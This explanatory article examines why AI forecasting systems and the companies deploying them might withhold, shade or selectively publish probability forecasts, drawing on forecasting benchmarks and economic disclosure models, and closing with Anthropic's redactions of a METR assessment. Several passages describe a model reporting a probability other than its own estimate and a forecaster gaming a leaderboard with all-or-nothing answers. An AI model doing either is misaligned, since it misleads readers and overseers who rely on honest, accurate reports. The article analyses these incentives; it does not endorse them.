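# Incentives for AI forecasting systems to withhold or distort their predictions

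## What forecasting systems do, and who controls what they report

A forecasting system is an AI model, together with its tools and instructions, that outputs probabilities for future events, such as a 7% chance that a bill becomes law by June or a 70% chance that a central bank cuts interest rates at its next meeting. In 2026, the best systems forecast about as well as the most skilled people. Companies sell access to them, enter them in public tournaments and sometimes trade on their forecasts.

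A forecast can lose value as it spreads. Someone who knows that an event is more likely than others think can buy an asset cheaply or prepare early, but the advantage shrinks as others learn the same thing. The *private value* of a forecast is what its holder gains from others not having it, which is a reason to withhold it. A forecaster may also gain from what people believe or do after reading the forecast, as a drug company would gain from a high published probability that regulators will approve its drug. Any such gain, apart from a reward for accuracy, is an *outside stake*, and it gives the forecaster a reason to distort the forecast. Economists have studied both incentives in stock analysts, traders and paid experts for decades. The same incentives now apply to forecasts that machines can produce by the thousand.

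### From a question to a probability

The AI company Thinking Machines Lab and the forecasting start-up Mantic report in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* that the most successful approach in forecasting tournaments has been to take an off-the-shelf language model and add software that gathers the right context for it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, describes one such system, built by the start-up Cassi AI. The system splits the question into sub-questions, writes search queries, retrieves recent material and discards whatever is outdated or irrelevant. Several models then produce forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and gives the final number.

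A run of this kind takes minutes and costs a few dollars. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) points out that hiring a team of superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate records in forecasting tournaments, takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars. Much of the machine's advantage comes from how much research it can do. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) estimates that a language model does in half an hour the research that would take him a week. He works with the forecasting company Preseen, whose agent read Amharic election results in the Ethiopian election board's PDFs to answer one tournament question and followed Vatican newsletters for another.

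The cost is still falling. Thinking Machines Lab's *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) reports that Mantic trained a small model that is roughly as accurate as Anthropic's Fable 5.2 at its medium setting, for a fifteenth of the price per forecast. To show what that allows, Mantic made 100,000 forecasts in one batch. They covered revenue and earnings per share for every company in the S&P 500 under 50 scenarios, with one forecast assuming the scenario happens and another assuming it does not. The post estimates that major prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs, cover only about 1,000 issues of general interest. So most of the forecasts a system can produce have no public price to compare them with, and outsiders will often not know that they exist.

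### How accurate the systems are

The main public comparison with superforecasters is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. It has two kinds of question. Software generates *dataset questions* from series such as economic statistics and share prices, and looking up base rates helps a lot with these. *Market questions* come from prediction platforms and more often need judgment about one-off events. The benchmark grades answers by Brier score, where lower is better. The score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

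A few months before the July announcement, superforecasters led the best models by 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected parity for November 2026. Parity came early. By July, the institute could no longer find a statistically significant difference between the superforecasters and systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind, and Cassi's system ranked above the superforecaster median on market questions. The margins of error overlap considerably, and the institute interprets the result as parity rather than a win for the systems.

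Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, disputes even the claim that machines have matched human forecasters. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the benchmark compares steadily improving machines with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024. The institute acknowledges this. It compensates with a statistical extrapolation that it says grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for the autumn.

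A second complaint about ForecastBench, which matters more for the economics of secrecy, is that it gives each forecaster the current market price on market questions. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum contributor, found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark by 11 August scored worse than the price they were given. None, including the superforecasters, reliably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) had already warned in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a model can match human accuracy by copying human forecasts from its training data or search results. A system can tie with superforecasters by staying close to the market price, but it can make money against that price only where it has information the price does not yet reflect.

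The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a test in which bots cannot see the forecasts of the professionals they compete with, which makes copying harder. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a pooled team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two teams' probabilities for the actual outcome, so a gap of 0.26 means that the professionals typically gave that outcome about 0.3% more probability, in relative terms. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20 points, or about 22% more. Individual professionals still took the top four places in summer 2026, and a team pooling all 274 bots did much worse than the team of the best ten.

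In the Metaculus Cup, where people and bots compete for the same prizes, Preseen's system came third in spring 2026. On 20 August, a bot led the summer Cup and AI systems held five of the top ten places, though de Neufville considers such standings closer to exhibition results than to a strict head-to-head comparison. The autumn Cup does not end until 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

All of this concerns ordinary questions about whether something will happen. AI systems have done worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another occurs. When Alexander wrote in November 2026, the experts he consulted still placed AI below top superforecasters on these questions, and about a year earlier researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute had found the models of the time significantly weaker on them. Causal questions, which governments and companies would most like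 to ask, are harder still. For example, a failing economy may both decide an election and lead to a recession, so a forecast can be correct that a recession will follow if a candidate wins without showing whether the winner did any harm.

The other known weakness is in forecasting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top human and machine forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics, before the end of the year, and AI solved one within months.

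### Model, deployer and reader

The model produces a probability. The *deployer* is the company that runs the forecasting system and decides which of its outputs to release. The *reader* is anyone who receives the forecast and acts on it. For example, *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), published by Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, lists AI probabilities alongside those of experts and the Metaculus community. Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch supplied the reasoning behind the AI figures. Visitors can compare the probabilities and read the reasoning, but they cannot tell from the page what else those companies' systems produced that month.

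A model can report a forecast that differs from its own estimate. The company that deploys it can also alter, delay or withhold what the model produces. These problems need largely different remedies. Better training doesn't stop a deployer from editing forecasts, and an honest deployer may unknowingly pass on a forecast that the model distorted.

A model's "own estimate" is hard to define because a model asked the same question five times can give five different probabilities. This is why many builders run it repeatedly and combine the answers. A workable definition is the probability the system would act on if only being right mattered, such as the one it would use to place bets, and saying that a system "believes" 70% is shorthand for this.

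Readers can fail to get an accurate forecast for several reasons, only some of which involve dishonesty. *Withholding* means not reporting a forecast, or reporting it late. *Shading* means reporting a probability that differs from the one the forecaster holds, such as 55% instead of 70%. *Selective release* is subtler because every published number is genuine. If a deployer runs 50 scenarios for a client's shares and publishes only the five most favorable, readers get a false picture. *Honest error* occurs when the system reports exactly what it believes but the belief is poor. De Neufville lists some ordinary causes: agents cannot always open web pages that people can read, they are sometimes too confident in their reasoning, and they sometimes misapply probability.

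An honest mistake and a deliberately skewed forecast can look the same from outside. For example, an AI company that wanted to calm regulators might prefer that its system give low odds of rapid AI progress, and a reader who saw only the 5% forecast on the Millennium Problems could not rule out that motive. But human superforecasters made the same mistake, and Alexander reports that both groups have underestimated AI progress every year, which suggests the error was honest.

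A forecaster can have reason to shade its predictions even without a client or a trading account. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in 2023 that faces a long list of questions about American politics in 2025 and thinks the presidential election is a coin toss. The cautious strategy is to reflect that uncertainty in every answer, but the forecaster is more likely to top a leaderboard if it picks one winner and answers everything as though that candidate had already won. This yields excellent scores half the time and fails completely the other half, a gamble that a developer who cares only about first place may accept.

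### A contract at 40 cents

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a certain event happens and nothing if it does not. It trades at 40 cents, which is roughly a market forecast of 40%. A forecasting system outputs a probability of 70%. Its deployer can buy 1,000 contracts at the current price, and nobody else has the system's forecast. If the deployer published this forecast, the price would move to 60 cents.

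Whether the 70% deserves trust depends first on *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about seven in ten occur. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster informative. If 30% of the questions in a set turn out "yes", a forecaster that answers 30% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no information specific to any question. Calibration is also a property of a whole record, so a single forecast can neither confirm nor refute it, and the record that outsiders check lacks any forecasts the deployer never released.

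A system's 70% forecasts might come true about seven times in ten overall but much less often when the market stood at 40%, because in some of those cases traders had information the system lacked. Dominus's finding is a reason to take this possibility seriously. The example assumes that the system's 70% is still well founded after accounting for the market price, and good benchmark scores would not be enough to justify that assumption.

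The price stops at 60 cents because readers *update*, which means they revise their earlier beliefs by as much as the new evidence warrants. A probability of 40% is odds of 2 to 3, and 60% is odds of 3 to 2, so publication multiplies the odds by 2.25. This means readers treat a published 70% as 2.25 times as likely to appear when the event is going to happen as when it is not. To reach 70%, they would need a multiplier of 3.5. If they thought the published number had no connection with the event, the multiplier would be 1 and the price would stay at 40 cents.

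The right multiplier depends partly on how good the system is and partly on what readers think the deployer does with its output. The deployer could publish 70% at once, buy contracts before publishing, publish a different number, or say nothing, and its best choice depends on how readers will respond. Economists analyse such mutual dependence by looking for an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own. If readers take every published figure at face value, and a deployer with contracts to sell announces 90% when its system's forecast is 70%, their strategies are not an equilibrium, because readers are overpaying and would do better to discount the figure. The move to 60 cents therefore lasts only as long as readers' trust in the published number fits what the deployer does.

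## How trading profit makes a forecast worth hiding

If the system's 70% forecast is right, each 40-cent contract is worth 70 cents on average. A deployer that buys 1,000 contracts before publishing the forecast pays $400 for something worth $700, an expected profit of $300. If it publishes first, the price rises to 60 cents, the same contracts cost $600, and the expected profit falls to $100. Staying silent until the purchase is complete is therefore worth $200, the 20-cent price increase times 1,000 contracts.

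These figures are averages. On any one bet, the early buyer has a 70% chance of gaining $600 and otherwise loses its $400. The 70% forecast may also be too high. If the true probability is 50%, buying at 40 cents still earns an expected $100, but nobody should buy at 60 cents, so keeping the forecast secret is worth $100. If the market's 40% was right, secrecy is worth nothing, although a deployer that trusted its system would still keep the forecast secret.

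### Private profit and public use

The deployer's profit comes at the expense of whoever sold at 40 cents. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, showed that knowing the future early can be worth a lot to one person and nothing to the community. His model has a single good, corn, and a population of identical people. Each person has 100 units now. Next year, each will have 200 if state *a* occurs (a 60% chance) or 80 if state *b* occurs. People can trade claims to next year's corn that pay out in only one of the two states. When supply and demand balance, a claim to one unit in state *a* trades for 0.3 units of today's corn, and a claim to one unit in state *b* trades for 0.5 because corn would be scarcer.

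Suppose one person secretly learns that *a* will occur. He sells his 80 claims on *b*, which are now worthless, for 40 units of today's corn. He uses the corn to buy 133 more claims on *a*, and next year he has 333 units instead of 200. If everyone learns that *a* will occur, claims on *b* become worthless and the price of claims on *a* rises to 0.5, but nobody trades because everyone is in the same position. They all end up with 200 units, as they would have without the forecast. Hirshleifer concludes that the community should pay nothing for the information.

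That conclusion holds only if people can do nothing with a forecast except trade on it. Hirshleifer then lets each person invest one unit of today's corn to produce 2.5 units next year, but they must choose in advance which state the investment will pay off in. At the original prices, 2.5 units in state *b* are worth 1.25 units today, while 2.5 units in state *a* are worth only 0.75, so everyone invests for *b*. If the news that *a* will occur is public, prices change, everyone invests for *a* and the community is better off. Someone who learns the news secretly still invests for *b*, even though he knows the investment will produce nothing, because he can sell claims to its output in advance at the old price.

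So a secret forecast can harm people who never trade. If a firm foresees a drought and buys grain contracts without publishing its forecast, farmers who could have planted a hardier crop don't, and their loss doesn't appear in the firm's accounts. In Hirshleifer's example with investment, someone who secretly knows that *a* is coming ends up with 337.5 units next year, against 202.5 if everyone knows, so that person prefers secrecy even though publication would make the community richer.

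### Why the price does not already reflect the forecast

A deployer can profit only if the market price is wrong. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) argue that the price has to stay somewhat wrong even when other people can do the same research, because otherwise nobody would do it. Traders in their model can pay a fixed cost to learn something about an asset's return, or save the money and infer what they can from the price. When informed traders buy, the price rises, which passes some of their information to everyone else. If the price revealed all of their information, nobody would pay for research. The price would then contain no information and a single trader could profit by paying for some, so neither a fully informative price nor a complete absence of research can last.

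Random variation in the asset's supply resolves the paradox. When the price rises, uninformed traders cannot tell whether informed traders are buying or supply is low, so research keeps some of its value. More people pay for research until the benefit just covers the cost.

In the example that Grossman and Stiglitz solve, the remaining advantage depends on the cost of research, *c*, and the traders' aversion to risk, *a*. As long as some traders pay for research and others do not, the variance of the return for someone who sees only the price is e^(2*ac*) times the variance for someone who did the research. If *ac* is 0.1, uninformed traders face 22% more variance. If research then becomes ten times cheaper, they face only 2% more. Forecasts that cost a few dollars should therefore make prices more accurate, and secrets less valuable, in any market where many traders can buy them. In the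 model, however, every trader can buy the same research at the same cost. A firm whose system is much better than its rivals' would keep a larger advantage.

Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, worked out how a single trader should profit from private information and how much of that information the trading reveals. An asset's true value *v* has mean *p*₀, the opening price, and standard deviation σᵥ. The informed trader knows *v* and chooses an order *x*. Noise traders, who buy and sell for unrelated reasons, place a combined order *u* with mean zero and standard deviation σᵤ. Market makers, the dealers who take the other side of each trade, see only the total, *x* + *u*, and set the price equal to their best estimate of *v* given that total.

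Suppose the market makers raise the price by an amount λ for each share in the total order. The informed trader then expects to pay *p*₀ + λ*x* per share and to make a profit of (*v* − *p*₀ − λ*x*)*x*. This is largest when *x* = (*v* − *p*₀)/2λ, so the trader stops buying when the order has pushed the expected price halfway to the true value. The market makers anticipate this and choose λ so that the price is right on average. Together, the two conditions give:

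*x* = (σᵤ/σᵥ)(*v* − *p*₀)  and  λ = σᵥ/(2σᵤ)

For example, if a share opens at $100, σᵥ is $10 and σᵤ is 1,000 shares, each share ordered moves the price by half a cent. A trader who knows that the share is worth $110 orders 1,000 and expects to pay $105 each and make $5,000. Ordering 2,000 would push the expected price to $110 and leave no profit, while ordering 500 would get a better price but earn only $3,750. Averaged over everything the trader might learn, the expected profit is σᵥσᵤ/2, which here is also $5,000.

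The trade reveals part of what the trader knows. Once the market makers have seen the total order, the variance of *v* is exactly half what it was, however much noise trading there is. More noise makes the informed trader's order harder to detect, so the trader places a larger one, and the two effects cancel. When Kyle allows many rounds of trading, the trader spreads the purchases out, and the price gradually comes to reflect everything the trader knew. A deployer that trades on its forecasts is in effect releasing them slowly through the price and earning money from the delay.

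By Kyle's profit formula, a forecast is more worth hiding when there is more uninformed trading in the market. If σᵤ were 10 shares instead of 1,000, the same knowledge would earn $50. The exact figures don't carry over to a contract that pays $1 or nothing, and no real forecaster knows the value for certain. The trader in the model also has no informed rival, and buying slowly is much less attractive when another firm may have the same forecast and buy first.

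### What publication does to a profitable method

A forecast of a single event loses its trading value when the event happens, but the method behind it can keep earning money. Publishing the method may therefore cost far more than publishing one forecast. The best evidence on this comes from academic finance, where researchers regularly publish ways to predict which stocks will do well.

*Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) examined 97 such predictors. Portfolios built on each predictor earned, on average, 26% less after the original study's data ended but before publication, and 58% less after publication, than they had in the original data.

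Only part of the 58% fall can count as the loss from revealing a secret, because returns were already lower before publication. Researchers who search through enough data will find patterns that are partly luck, and these fade whether or not anyone publishes them. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% fall before publication as the most that this could explain, and attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the predictors from the publications. That is a drop of about 43% from what the strategies were earning just before publication. They also found that returns were higher for portfolios concentrated in stocks that are risky or hard to trade, where one would expect competitors to be slowest to remove a profit.

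The decline seems to be steeper for strategies published more recently. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* (Falck, Rej and Thesmar, 2021) found that the fall in the Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) grew by 5 percentage points for each later year of publication. Publication year alone explained 30% of the variation between strategies. This could mean that more money now chases each published strategy, or that newer strategies owe more to luck in the original data. Publication year can't distinguish between these explanations.

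It is unclear how well these numbers apply to AI forecasting. A stock predictor is often a formula that any fund can copy, whereas a description of a forecasting system may leave out the details that make it work. Still, a firm that publishes a profitable method should expect to lose much, but not all, of the profit from it.

### Selling the forecast instead

A deployer can also sell its forecast. Hirshleifer thought this could pay better than trading, because the seller can profit from its customers' wealth as well as its own. But anyone can claim to know the future, and he saw that a seller might struggle to prove its information is real.

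Selling a forecast to many customers also reduces its value to each of them. If 500 funds buy the same 70% forecast and all try to buy the contract at 40 cents, the price will quickly approach 70 cents, and other investors can infer the forecast from the price for free. *Noise and aggregation of information in large markets* (García and Urošević, 2011) restates a solution that the economists Anat Admati and Paul Pfleiderer found in 1986, in which a monopolist sells every investor a signal of limited precision. The seller might add a different random error for each customer, so that one receives 64% and another 77%. Customers trade more cautiously on a less precise forecast, so other investors can learn less from the price, and each customer's forecast is still worth paying for.

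García and Urošević find that when random trading is small relative to the number of investors, the seller does best by offering a newsletter with the lowest possible precision. They cite three studies that found little information in real investment newsletters. In García and Sangiorgi (2011), *Information Sales and Strategic Trading*, the seller does best by selling either very imprecise information to as many people as possible or the most precise information it can to a few. Selling to many spreads trading risk more widely, while selling to a few limits competition between buyers.

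A buyer who pays extra for exclusivity has to trust that the seller will not supply rivals later. Liu, Ma and Veldkamp (2025) argue in *Data sales and data dilution* that buyers' lack of trust keeps the price of data low even when the seller is a monopolist. Contracts offer limited protection, because the seller can alter the data slightly and sell it as a new product. A forecasting firm could run its system again and sell a forecast of 68% instead of 70%. Subscriptions make it more profitable to limit sales, because a seller that supplies too many buyers will earn less when its existing customers renew. Liu and colleagues examined more than 3,000 products on an online data marketplace. Over 80% were sold by subscription and 64% as a one-time purchase, and many were sold both ways.

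A forecaster can sell shares in a fund that trades on a forecast instead of handing the forecast over. Admati and Pfleiderer (1990), in *Direct and Indirect Sale of Information*, compare this with selling the information directly. The fund gives the seller more control over how heavily anyone trades on the forecast. When pricing is simple and the traders are identical, direct sale can capture more of the information's value to buyers, so the better choice depends on how much the market price reveals.

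Some firms may want to both sell forecasts and trade on them. *Markets for Information*, a theoretical working paper, considers information that is also useful to the seller's competitors and whose quality buyers cannot verify. Firms still sell such information, but their reports are typically noisy. The seemingly obvious remedy of barring firms that trade from selling information worsens another problem in this model, where firms already invest too little in acquiring it.

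### What forecasting firms do now

FutureSearch both sells forecasts and trades. Alexander wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that he paid the company $8 for a forecast of whether respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The company told him that it was beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, which balances bets on rising and falling prices so that returns depend little on the overall market. It claimed similar margins on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket.

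Preseen has traded too, and at the time of the post it was offering its forecasts to a limited group of test users. Its founder said the system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, which would mean doubling the money about every two weeks.

The firms reported these profit figures themselves. Alexander believes them, though he allows that FutureSearch's result against the stock market could be luck. The sample is also selective, because people whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about them at a conference. Preseen's small starting sum makes its figure more plausible than it first sounds. Alexander explains that a human trader who finds a mispriced contract can put in only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects, and then needs hours to find the next one. An AI system can bet on hundreds of markets a week.

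The same limit explains why the gains could not continue. Alexander asked the founder whether he could do the same again over another seven months, which would have turned $2 million into something like $200 billion. The founder said no, because his system had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and people with similar systems had started to compete for what was left. By this account, the easy profits lasted less than a year.

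Automated competition has probably increased since then. In September, the investing app Public began letting customers use AI agents to trade on Kalshi (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*). The agents turn a customer's instructions into fixed rules, which the customer must approve, so they are not forecasting systems. But they can respond to a change in the odds when the customer isn't watching, so some obvious mispricings should disappear sooner.

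Numerai, founded in 2015, uses the fund model. It runs a hedge fund and a tournament in which outside contributors, including AI agents, submit predictions about financial markets. Hedgeweek's *Numerai AUM surges towards $1bn as AI hedge fund prepares soft-close*, from December 2026, reports that Numerai's assets grew from about $540 million to more than $900 million in a year. These figures come from a company announcement, and they don't measure forecasting skill, because assets grow through new deposits as well as investment gains. Numerai plans to close its main fund to new investors at $1 billion. A fund might do this because larger trades move prices further against it, as in Kyle's model, but an approaching deadline can also attract investors.

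Mantic has built its reputation on tournaments and published research rather than on claims of trading profits. But stock investors would pay for its bulk forecasts of company earnings, and those forecasts would be worth less if everyone had them.

### When publishing pays

Forecasting firms can attract customers by publishing good tournament results and their reasoning, such as the rationales on Bright Line Watch's site. A public record helps with the problem Hirshleifer identified, that buyers cannot easily tell real foreknowledge from an empty claim. In the 40-cent example, publishing before trading costs the deployer $200. If the publicity led to 25 more sales at FutureSearch's price of $8, it would bring in $200, before the cost of producing the forecasts.

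The firm can also choose which forecasts to publish. A forecast about the common cold in 2040 makes a good demonstration and is worth little to traders, while a forecast of a company's next earnings may be worth a lot. If the firm publishes only the first kind, it can build an honest public record that gives readers little idea of how well it predicts share prices.

Trading can also create a reason to publish. In Hirshleifer's model, the person who secretly learns that *a* is coming can convert everything he owns, not just his claims on *b*, into claims on *a*. His wealth is worth 200 units of today's corn, which buys 667 claims at the old price of 0.3. If the news then becomes public, the price rises to 0.5 and his wealth to 333 units. He therefore has a reason to spread the news once he has bought.

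The deployer with 1,000 contracts is in the same position. If it buys at 40 cents, publishes its 70% forecast and sells at 60 cents, it makes $200. Holding the contracts would earn an expected $300, but with a 30% chance of losing $400, and the money would be unavailable until the outcome was known. A small firm with another trade in mind may prefer to sell. It could then sell at a higher price by announcing a forecast above 70%, if readers believed it.

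For a single forecast, trading profit is mainly a reason to delay publication. The deployer has reason to stay silent longer if it is still buying, or if it expects to use the same method again and a published forecast would show competitors where to look.

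## When silence gives the forecast away, and when it does not

A deployer that has bought contracts and now wants to sell them gains from a high published forecast. If readers know this and the deployer publishes nothing, they may suspect that its forecast is low. In separate papers from 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that, under certain conditions, such suspicion of silence leads everyone with anything better than the worst possible news to reveal it. Economists call this *unraveling*.

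### How silence unravels

Suppose a contract pays $1 if regulators approve a drug, and a deployer that holds 1,000 of these contracts wants to sell them. Readers know that the deployer's AI system has forecast the chance of approval. They think the forecast is equally likely to be any number from 0% to 100%, so the contract trades at 50 cents. The deployer can keep the forecast secret or publish it with proof that it is genuine. Readers trust the system, so the price would move to the published figure.

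If silence left the price at 50 cents, the deployer would publish any forecast above 50% and hide the rest. Readers can work out that the hidden forecasts would average 25%, so they would pay only 25 cents after a silence. But a deployer with a 40% forecast would then get 15 cents more per contract by publishing it. If deployers publish everything above 25%, the hidden forecasts average 12.5%, so a deployer with a 20% forecast would publish too. Each time readers lower what they will pay after a silence, deployers publish the highest of the forecasts still hidden, until readers will pay nothing after a silence. In practice, both sides can foresee this result without going through the rounds.

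The argument assumes that the deployer can prove its forecast at no cost. It also assumes that readers know the forecast exists, know whether the deployer wants a high or low price, and draw the right conclusion from silence. When one of these conditions fails, some forecasts stay hidden, and in simple cases one can calculate which.

### When publishing has a cost

Proving a forecast might require an outside auditor, or might show competitors how the system works. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that even a small fixed cost lets some bad news stay hidden. Call the cost per contract *c* and the lowest forecast that the deployer publishes *t*. The hidden forecasts lie between 0 and *t*, so they average *t*/2, and that is the price after a silence. A deployer whose forecast is exactly *t* must do equally well either way:

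*t* − *c* = *t*/2, so *t* = 2*c*

If publishing costs $100, or 10 cents for each of the 1,000 contracts, the deployer withholds every forecast below 20%, and the price after silence is 10 cents. A deployer with a 15% forecast could raise the price by 5 cents by publishing, but would pay 10 cents per contract. Once the cost reaches 50 cents per contract, no forecast is worth publishing and silence carries no information.

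*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows, however, that full disclosure can survive a cost of publishing if that cost is never more than the published information is worth. Suppose an auditor takes 30% of whatever price the published forecast brings. A deployer at the top of any hidden group keeps 70% of its forecast's value by publishing and gets only 50% by hiding, so it publishes, and the group unravels as before. If the auditor takes 60%, the deployer keeps only 40% by publishing, and everyone can stay silent.

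Even at 60%, readers could in principle force deployers to disclose everything by treating any silence as the worst possible news. Bertomeu and colleagues think that outcome is unlikely to last, because a silent deployer could suggest that readers treat its silence as average news instead. Every deployer would prefer that, so all of them would stay silent, and readers would be right to treat silence as average news.

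### When readers are unsure that a forecast exists

A deployer that never asked its system about the drug has no forecast to publish, and it cannot easily prove that it never asked. Ronald Dye in 1985, and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon in 1988, showed that in such cases senders who do have information can withhold bad news, because their audience cannot tell them from senders who have no information.

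Suppose publishing is free again, but there is only a 50% chance that the deployer has a forecast. Silence can now come from a deployer with no forecast, whose contracts are worth 50 cents on average, or from one with a forecast below *t*, whose contracts are worth *t*/2 on average. The first case has probability ½ and the second has probability ½*t*. The average value after a silence is therefore:

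(½ × ½ + ½*t* × *t*/2) / (½ + ½*t*) = (1 + *t*²) / (2 + 2*t*)

At the threshold, publishing and staying silent lead to the same price, so this average must equal *t*. That gives *t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0, so *t* = √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

The deployer hides every forecast below 41%, and readers pay 41 cents for a contract when it stays silent. A deployer that thinks the drug has a 5% chance can sell at 41 cents, because readers cannot tell it from one that never asked for a forecast. About 29% of silences conceal a forecast. Deployers that really have no forecast bear part of the cost, since they sell contracts for 41 cents that are worth 50 cents on average.

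The threshold below which the deployer hides its forecast depends on how likely readers think it is that the deployer has one. If they think the chance is 90%, it hides only forecasts below 24%, but if they think the chance is 10%, it hides almost everything below 49%. The deployer hides more if publishing costs money. With a 50% chance of a forecast and a cost of 10 cents, a formula in Bertomeu and colleagues' paper puts the threshold at 52%, so the deployer would hide a forecast of 51% even though that is above readers' initial estimate of 50%.

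### Costs that readers cannot see

Bertomeu and colleagues treat both obstacles as special cases of a disclosure cost that the sender knows and readers can only guess. A fixed cost is the same for every sender, while a sender with no information has an infinite cost. Real companies presumably fall between these extremes, because outsiders can rarely tell how much a company would lose by publishing.

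Suppose half of all deployers can publish for free, the other half would lose 40 cents per contract, and readers cannot tell them apart. In equilibrium, the price after a silence is about 28 cents, so the first group publishes every forecast above 28% and the second publishes only those above 68%. One deployer may publish a 30% forecast while another hides a 65% one, and readers who treated all silence as bad news would badly misjudge the second. Uncertainty about costs also reduces publication in this example. Deployers publish 52% of forecasts, compared with 60% if they all had the average cost of 20 cents.

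Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to managers' forecasts of their companies' earnings. Many of the published forecasts were bad news, which simpler disclosure models have trouble explaining. The estimated cost of disclosure was high on average and varied a lot between companies. But the model treats anything that keeps a manager quiet as a cost, so the estimates don't show how much of the silence came from fear of competitors and how much from fear of lawsuits or from ignorance.

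### Readers who are too trusting

Even when all the other conditions hold, readers may not be suspicious enough of silence. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). They paired volunteers in a laboratory and gave one member of each pair, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5. The sender could show the number to the other player or say nothing, but could not lie. The other player then guessed the number. Senders earned more for higher guesses, and guessers earned more for accurate ones.

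Senders showed high numbers but often hid lower ones, whereas full unraveling would have led everyone with a number above 1 to reveal it. Guesses after a silence were too high on average, so senders benefited from hiding low numbers. Senders predicted those guesses accurately on average, which suggests that they stayed silent because they understood the guessers rather than because they misunderstood the game. Guessers became more skeptical after repeated feedback about the hidden numbers.

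People who read forecasts rarely get that feedback, because a forecast that a deployer withholds usually stays hidden after the event. Professional traders should be more suspicious than laboratory volunteers, but they may not set the price alone. Suppose the price after a silence is the average of two groups' estimates, where one group ignores the silence and stays at 50 cents and the other draws the correct inference from it. If publishing is free and everyone knows the forecast exists, the deployer hides every forecast below 33% and sells contracts worth about 17 cents on average for 33 cents.

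### Why a forecasting company can usually stay quiet

Readers usually cannot tell whether a withheld forecast is more likely to be high or low. The drug example assumes they know that the deployer wants to sell. A deployer that is still buying wants a low price and would hide a high forecast. If readers don't know the deployer's position, they might infer from silence that its forecast is far from the market price. That is a reason to trade carefully, but not to buy or sell.

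They also rarely know which questions the deployer has asked. Nobody expects Mantic to publish all 100,000 forecasts in its earnings batch, so the absence of any one of them means little. But when a forecast costs only a few dollars, readers can assume that every serious forecasting company has one for a prominent question, such as the outcome of the next central bank meeting. That puts the company closer to the 24% threshold than the 49% one. Silence should therefore be most informative on prominent questions, where many firms have forecasts and a secret one is probably worth less.

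The hardest condition to meet is that the deployer can prove its forecast was the system's best estimate. A deployer can show a log in which its system gave a probability of 70%, or seal the forecast in advance and open it later, but neither proves that 70% was the best estimate. Suppose the deployer runs the system five times, and each answer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 60% and 80%. The highest answer will be about 77% on average, and the deployer can publish a genuine log of that run. The outcome of a single event can't show whether the forecast was the system's best estimate either. Silence gives a forecast away only if a deployer with good news can distinguish itself from one with bad news. When both can produce an impressive log, readers discount published forecasts, so deployers gain less by publishing and silence becomes less suspicious.

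### Anthropic's redactions

Companies have reasons for silence besides trading. A published forecast that a product will fail could bring a lawsuit from its maker, and an unpublished one could later become evidence that the deployer knew of the danger. A forecast of harm might also prompt regulators to act. Two episodes from late 2026 involved the other common reasons, competition and danger to the public, though the companies withheld findings rather than forecasts. The episodes are useful comparisons because the public knows the companies withheld something, which is seldom true of an unpublished forecast.

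METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published assessment, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

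Anthropic's explanation was that the material could help other AI developers go faster. This is a commercial reason, but anyone who worries about the pace of AI development also has reason not to want every company to learn the same methods. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) gave the same reason on the company's behalf when refusing to send the full report to a committee of the British House of Commons. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

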